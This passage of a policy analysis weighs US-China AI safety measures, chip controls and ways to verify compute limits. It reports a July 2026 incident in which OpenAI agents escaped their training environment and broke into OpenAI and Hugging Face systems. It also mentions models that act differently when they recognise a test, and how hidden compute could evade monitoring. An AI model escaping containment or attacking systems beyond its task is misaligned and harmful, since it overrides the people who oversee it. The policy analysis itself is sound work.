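Any deal involving chips depends on whether Beijing believes the relief will last. A president can license chip sales without Congress, but this also makes the promise weak, because that president or the next one can cancel the licences. Washington banned the H20 and released it within four months. It later opened sales of the H200, and within a year of that it restricted rented compute.

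Congress can overrule a president who is willing to sell, much as its Jackson-Vanik amendment undid the 1972 trade agreement with Moscow. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before the present Congress, would let lawmakers block advanced chip sales to China much as they can already block arms sales. In early December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, which presidents seldom veto. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the controls are bipartisan, as Anthropic says. Morrison Foerster expects Congress to scrutinise closely how the administration handles chips reaching China.

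The November rule is another reason for doubt. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made contestable claims in the rule about whether past data centre deployments serving Chinese companies were legal. A company that relied on Washington's earlier tolerance may now face an investigation, and Chinese officials will conclude that they should not rely on such tolerance again.

Because of Congress, Beijing can be fairly sure that Washington would restore controls if China broke an agreement, but much less sure that Washington would leave them off if China kept it. American negotiators worry about China's compliance. They could see how many chips they had sold but, as with fentanyl, not how strictly Chinese officials were enforcing a safety rule inside Chinese companies.

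A bargain requires less trust if both sides can stop at any time without having lost much, because it then hardly matters that Congress may cancel the relief next year. Exchanging a few months of rented compute for a few months of compliance would meet this condition. A large sale of chips or a Chinese disclosure of secret test results would not, because neither government could take back what it had given. Washington could also leave chips alone and offer concessions on things it already treats as tradable, such as tariffs or the rule on affiliates, but the safety agreement would then depend on the tariff truce.

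Existing overseas data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get their licences. The number, length and conditions of the licences BIS grants will be the first real evidence of whether Washington means to deny Chinese companies this compute or sell it to them.

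## Which AI safety measures meet the conditions of the earlier cases?

Washington and Beijing could agree on AI safety measures other than compute limits without changing the chip controls. But the agreements would last only if they resembled the ones that earlier rivals kept.

The table applies the seven conditions from those cases to six measures, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. The entries are forecasts, and question marks again indicate the doubtful ones. Specialist control and regular use depend partly on how governments set up a measure, so those columns show what each measure would allow.

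| Measure | Equal exposure | Unwanted harm | Little revealed | Visible compliance | Specialists in charge | Coercion elsewhere | Regular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keeping AI help from criminals and terrorists | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes | No? | Yes |
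| Exchange of testing methods | Yes? | Yes | No? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| Red lines on loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes? | Yes? | No? |
| Limits on training, with inspection | No | Yes? | No | No? | Yes? | No | Yes |

All six measures meet the condition of unwanted harm fairly well, unlike fentanyl or the patrols off China. They differ more in what they would reveal. They are generally weak on visible compliance, because most of the relevant activity happens inside companies' computers, where a foreign government has no equivalent of radar.

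### Incident notices

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose a voluntary line for sharing urgent technical facts. Officials would use it for malfunctions, thefts of models by criminals and systems that escape control, but not to accuse each other or to discuss attacks that a government ordered. Civilian agencies would run it, since political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones. They suggest the State Department for the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

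Existing lines are unreliable and too slow. Officials must give 48 hours' notice before a call on the defence telephone link between the two countries. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI took administrator control of several computer clusters at another company, Hugging Face, in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

A notice would reveal that a company had lost control of a system, and perhaps which software flaw the system had used to break in. The other government's hackers could exploit that flaw until someone fixed it, so the sender might describe the remedy without saying how the system broke in. Compliance is a harder problem because a government that receives no notices can't tell whether its rival had no incidents or kept quiet about them, unless its own people were the victims.

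In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a body that would meet between emergencies to agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on the 1998 maritime talks between Washington and Beijing, which is a strange choice given how often Beijing has broken those talks off. The 1972 U.S.-Soviet naval agreement, with its yearly review of complaints, had the same functions and a much better record.

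### An agent breaks in abroad

The July incident shows how hard it would be to write an accurate notice. A swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Lim and Kok say there were 700 agents. Both companies are American, so the break-in did not become a dispute between governments. Suppose instead that the agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company, and that everyone had worked as fast as they did in July.

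The victim would probably notice before the developer did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach the same day, unaware that its own models were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI traced an attack on one of its internal systems and began cancelling credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some too, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same. It told the public on 21 July (Fortune, 2026).

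For at least four days, then, the victim knew about the attack but not its source, and the developer did not know that the attack was its own, so no official could have sent Beijing a correct explanation before 20 July. But Beijing could have asked about the attack, and if Washington had then asked its AI companies to check their logs, OpenAI might have found the source sooner. An incident channel may be more useful for questions like this than for notices, though the public plans describe only notices.

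OpenAI would next have to tell its own government. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that federal regulation is light and that some recent hacking incidents became known only when companies reported themselves. California requires large developers to report severe incidents to the state, but it normally allows 15 days, longer than the July episode took from detection to disclosure. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced how a state's report would reach the channel.

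Then officials would have to decide whether the event was serious enough to report. Elmgren and Koh would count an event if an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. The July break-in probably would not qualify, because the agents reached only a limited set of internal data and some credentials. The June break-in at an Australian government health statistics service probably would not either, since EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no sign of access to patients' records. Existing definitions don't settle which events are serious enough. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adopts a definition of a serious incident from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and contrasts it with California's, which applies only to models above a compute threshold.

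It also seems better to set the threshold at events the other government could mistake for an attack, rather than at events that cause damage. An agent that got into a power company's control system and changed nothing would do no harm, but officials in Beijing would have to consider whether Washington was preparing to cut off the electricity. This would cover far more cases, and the extra traffic would give the people on the line some practice.

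The message would have to give the time of the break-in, the systems affected, what the agent was trying to do and whether the company had stopped it. It would also need to state that the agent belonged to an American company and that the government had not ordered the attack. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel. This makes sense for accusations, but a message that left out whose agent it was would do little to calm Beijing.

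Nobody has defined what the Chinese side should reply. At a minimum, it would confirm receipt of the message and name an engineer as its contact. It would then want evidence. OpenAI contributed to a 23-page report that Hugging Face published about the attack, and a Chinese victim would want similar help. American officials might refuse, because logs of the break-in would show Beijing in detail what the agents could do.

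China's government could reasonably suspect an attack until someone sent a convincing explanation. Christopher LaRoche, whose article EconoTimes describes, fears this because the two countries have no common understanding of when to give notice or how to respond. Al-Sayed considers the worst case, in which an agent gets into military or nuclear command systems. American nuclear policy from 2022 leaves open a nuclear response to some strategic-scale non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

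AI has already contributed to one dangerous misreading. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring. The analyst's report falsely described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces had begun preparing to intercept it. The AI channel would not have helped, because the Americans did not yet know that this was an AI incident.

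A government could also order a cyberattack and then use the channel to report that a company's agent had escaped. This excuse would become less believable with each use, particularly if the two sides reviewed past incidents every year.

### Two nuclear precedents

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Moscow made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By September, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which China and the United States later joined. Under the convention, if radiation from an accident could cross a border and affect safety in another country, the government responsible must at once tell the countries at risk what happened, when and exactly where, either directly or through the International Atomic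 Energy Agency.

The nuclear accident convention has a physical threshold for reporting, and AI has no equivalent. A government also gains little by hiding a large radioactive release, because other countries' instruments will soon detect it, and the wind and the mix of isotopes help scientists identify the source. By contrast, Hugging Face could tell in July that an AI system had attacked it, but not who ran the system. The convention lets governments choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could likewise begin with companies' systems and leave out military ones, which would make it easier to sign.

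In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange messages in a fixed format around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks this model gives rivals a way to clarify actions that could lead to war, and that the fixed format would make governments work out in advance who needs to know what. The American centre is part of the State Department and has a military officer as deputy director. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI version with a deputy from CAISI.

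The risk reduction centres stayed in use because arms control agreements required the two governments to send particular messages, such as the missile-launch notices that Russia promised to continue after it suspended New START. The United States and China could open and staff AI offices now, but no agreement would require either office to send anything.

### Who would stay silent?

Al-Sayed's main objection to copying the nuclear centres is that governments use them to report their own actions, while private companies build and run the most advanced AI. She thinks a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, also noted that the plan left out the private sector.

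Chinese companies are under closer state control, but that doesn't guarantee better reporting. Local officials in Wuhan had reason to hide bad news from their superiors in January 2020, and an AI company's managers might have the same reason. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists direct lines between developers and the authorities among the measures China could still adopt.

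Elmgren and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but argue against waiting for it to improve, because AI is advancing too fast. They say a voluntary channel requires little and governments can strengthen reporting at the same time. This is persuasive for a contact line, but a government can't promise to report incidents its companies are free to hide, so a duty to notify would first need a domestic law requiring companies to disclose them.

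Some companies say they want such a system. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a global alert system to the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. It is easier for a company to endorse reporting in general than to report its own serious failures. But private ownership could make it easier for governments to be honest. When an American company loses control of its agents, Washington can admit it and blame the company, whereas Moscow could not have reported the smallpox outbreak in Aralsk without drawing attention to its own weapons programme.

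The country with the most advanced models may also gain from not reporting incidents, because an incident can reveal a new ability and that country has the most to hide. If most early incidents are American, Washington would send most of the notices and Beijing would receive most of the information. The imbalance may not be complete, since the German Marshall Fund's list of summer incidents includes one involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Elmgren and Koh think that roughly equal fears are the best protection against either side using the channel to extract concessions.

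Concealing an incident is also risky, because victims notice many break-ins, though they may not identify the source. As in the repeated game, even a modest chance of detection can keep a patient state honest. A concealed incident that came to light months later would look more like an attack than one the developer's government had reported.

Most of those who think cooperation is feasible suggest starting small. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, including information that is already public (China Daily). Sharing public information would reveal nothing new but would still let officials get used to one another. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejects arms control as a model because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He considers standards and guidelines more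 realistic. Chan's proposal is compatible with this view because sharing incident information doesn't limit weapons.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons revealed no secrets, and neither side would gain much by breaking it, so it matters little that nobody can verify compliance. The groundwork for the one-sentence statement took five years of unofficial talks, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*.

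Extending the promise to the AI that advises leaders would be harder. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. A rule about AI in warning systems would address this, but checking compliance would require each side to show the other how its command system works, which neither will do.

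A country takes less risk by sharing a safety design than by revealing its own system. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1960s. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A modern equivalent might be a rule that a warning reaches the president only after a sensor that uses no AI has confirmed it. American engineers could publish that principle without describing any American sensor.

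Another proposal, in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, is to put nuclear systems off limits and require human control over serious cyberattacks. The victim would have some chance of detecting a violation. But spies value access to nuclear systems, and a company's escaped AI agent could break the rule by accident, so the agreement would need a working incident channel.

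### Keeping AI help from criminals and terrorists

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models from criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Elmgren and Koh report that he expected talks within four to eight weeks. The published results of the September summit include no protocol.

Both countries would suffer from a criminal cyberattack on their banks or from a pathogen designed with AI's help. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as shared concerns in the unofficial talks. At the Security Council, Amodei suggested that governments start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, since every country could agree on it, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. The shared interest in preventing cyberattacks is more doubtful, because a government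 may tolerate hackers who mainly attack its rival.

Cyber cooperation would also require sensitive disclosures. If Washington warns Beijing that criminals are using a software flaw, Chinese hackers learn about it too. A biological test may include questions that a weapon-maker would ask, so the two sides would do better to exchange safeguards, such as ways of screening orders for dangerous DNA.

Compliance is unusually easy to check for models already on the market. Chinese experts can buy access to an American model and test whether it refuses to help with a weapon, and American experts can download many Chinese models and do the same, so neither side needs to send inspectors. The experts could not check models that companies keep for internal use, or how well companies protect their models from theft.

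The main obstacle is that Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which lets users remove safeguards, so a strict rule would restrict China's business more than America's. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", and China would probably say the same, especially while the United States is accusing these companies of distillation.

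Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Roytburg reports that when Hugging Face tried to use closed American models against July's attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so its staff used an open Chinese model. A protocol that restricted open models could have left an American company with fewer defences.

China issued new rules on fentanyl chemicals, but there is no clear evidence that it enforced them. A protocol on AI could end the same way, though Beijing would have a stronger interest in enforcing it because the criminals would also be attacking China.

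### Exchange of testing methods

Bessent's plan to share testing methods sounds modest. Bucknall and colleagues give reasons for caution. They identify four ways in which joint safety research could hurt a participant:

- it could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere;
- it could help a rival catch up;
- it could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid;
- it could give a rival the chance to plant hidden access in shared tools.

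They apply these to four kinds of cooperation, and judge shared written protocols and research on verification to be less difficult than shared infrastructure and tests of AI models. Testers need to get a model's best performance, and the methods for doing that can also improve the product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some companies have since built this into their models. A developer who wants a dangerous ability can also use a good test of it as a target.

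What officials call "testing methods" covers exchanges with very different risks of exposure. Tests of whether a model produces false or biased content reveal little, but tests of hacking ability can reveal a lot. This distinction seems sound, though the paper bases it more on reasoning than on the record of actual exchanges, and compares only risks, leaving benefits for later work.

The best subject may be how to build test environments that contain a model. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested technical exchanges on loss-of-control risks at the October event that China Daily covered, including on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to contain models during testing, and companies in both countries need the answer after the summer's escapes. Better containment does not make a model more capable, so each side would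 want the other to have it.

In an exchange between experts, each side would see only what the other shared, but neither would gain much by withholding information. Engineers could run the exchange and meet often, without waiting for agreement on other issues.

### Shared red lines on loss of control

In 2024 scientists from both countries agreed on things that AI systems should not do, such as improving themselves without human approval. Governments could adopt these limits without disclosing anything. Bucknall and colleagues consider written protocols well suited to rivals because the protocols mostly put common knowledge into an agreed form. The researchers also warn that governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies.

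Checking compliance is much harder. A government would have to know what models do inside a rival's laboratories, and it could not learn that without also learning the companies' methods. Governments may also be strongly tempted to cheat, since a self-improving system might bring a decisive lead. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 failed under similar conditions.

The line on self-improvement is also getting harder to define. Scher (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026) expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement took effect. If an engineer approves a hundred AI-proposed changes without reading most of them, a company could say that a human approved them, and a rival could dispute that.

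The two governments could avoid some of this by using the red lines more narrowly, as a trigger for reporting. When a system crossed one, the company would have to tell its own government, which would then have to tell the other. July's agents would have come close to the line on harmful attacks, because they carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered. The red lines would then supply part of the threshold that the incident channel lacks, and neither side would need to prove that nothing had happened in its laboratories.

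### Limits on training, with inspection

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a limit on compute into tracking new chips, making sure that chips in known data centres do only permitted work, and finding hidden chips. Tracking is currently the most manageable of the three, because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make their memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the chips. But an agreement with Beijing would also have to cover China's own chip factories.

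Hidden sites are harder to monitor. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre by its cooling equipment if it draws at least about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The next table adds how long each site would need to reach two possible limits on training, assuming that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of that.

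| Hidden H100 chips | Power | Can satellites find the site? | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, unless well hidden | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, unless hidden | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No, it fits in a shipping container | 32 years | 4 months |

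A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be roughly enforceable, because a site small enough to escape satellite detection would need years to exceed it. At 10²⁴, a single container of chips could exceed the limit within a few months. Some proposals set the limit that low, and negotiators would have to keep lowering it as better methods reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities. Around a million chips may also have no known owner, according to an estimate by Koopmanschap and Barten.

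Limits on research would be even harder to check. Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance, from whistleblowers to reviews of companies' code, but cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took less than eight H100s' worth of compute to develop. No known method would find every cluster of that size.

Declared data centres are also hard to monitor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much secret work an inspector could rule out by measuring a data centre's electricity use. In the worst case, the measurements ruled out none, because the possible hidden work exceeded the machine's whole declared capacity. If the inspector could also rerun the declared work under strict conditions, the possible hidden share fell to about 6 per cent. Chips can also sign reports of what they are running, but *Hardware-Level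 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this does not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, such as the largest training runs.

More promising methods would record less about the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to log traffic between a data centre and the outside world without either side having to trust the other's processors. The log would help inspectors check declared work afterwards, but it would not reveal undeclared sites. As a last resort, states could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests. The inspectors would learn little except how many chips the building held, but both countries would lose the income from those chips.

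Beijing already has reason to hide its chip count from Washington, and one draft treaty would give it another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher co-wrote, proposes a joint technical body that would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, whose intelligence services would also check compliance themselves. This would improve the odds of catching a violation, but it is the arrangement that an inspected state has most reason to fear.

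The precedents are mixed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) treats New START inspections as a clear precedent, although they stopped almost six years before the treaty expired. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest comparison. That treaty ran its full fifteen years, but in a much calmer period. Scher notes that members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse, and that none has ever done so.

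Washington and Beijing could work on verification long before they agree on any limit. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws, so that neither side can plant hidden access. Engineers from both countries could try the tools on a small cluster that does no secret work. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. The two governments' 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect in 1990.
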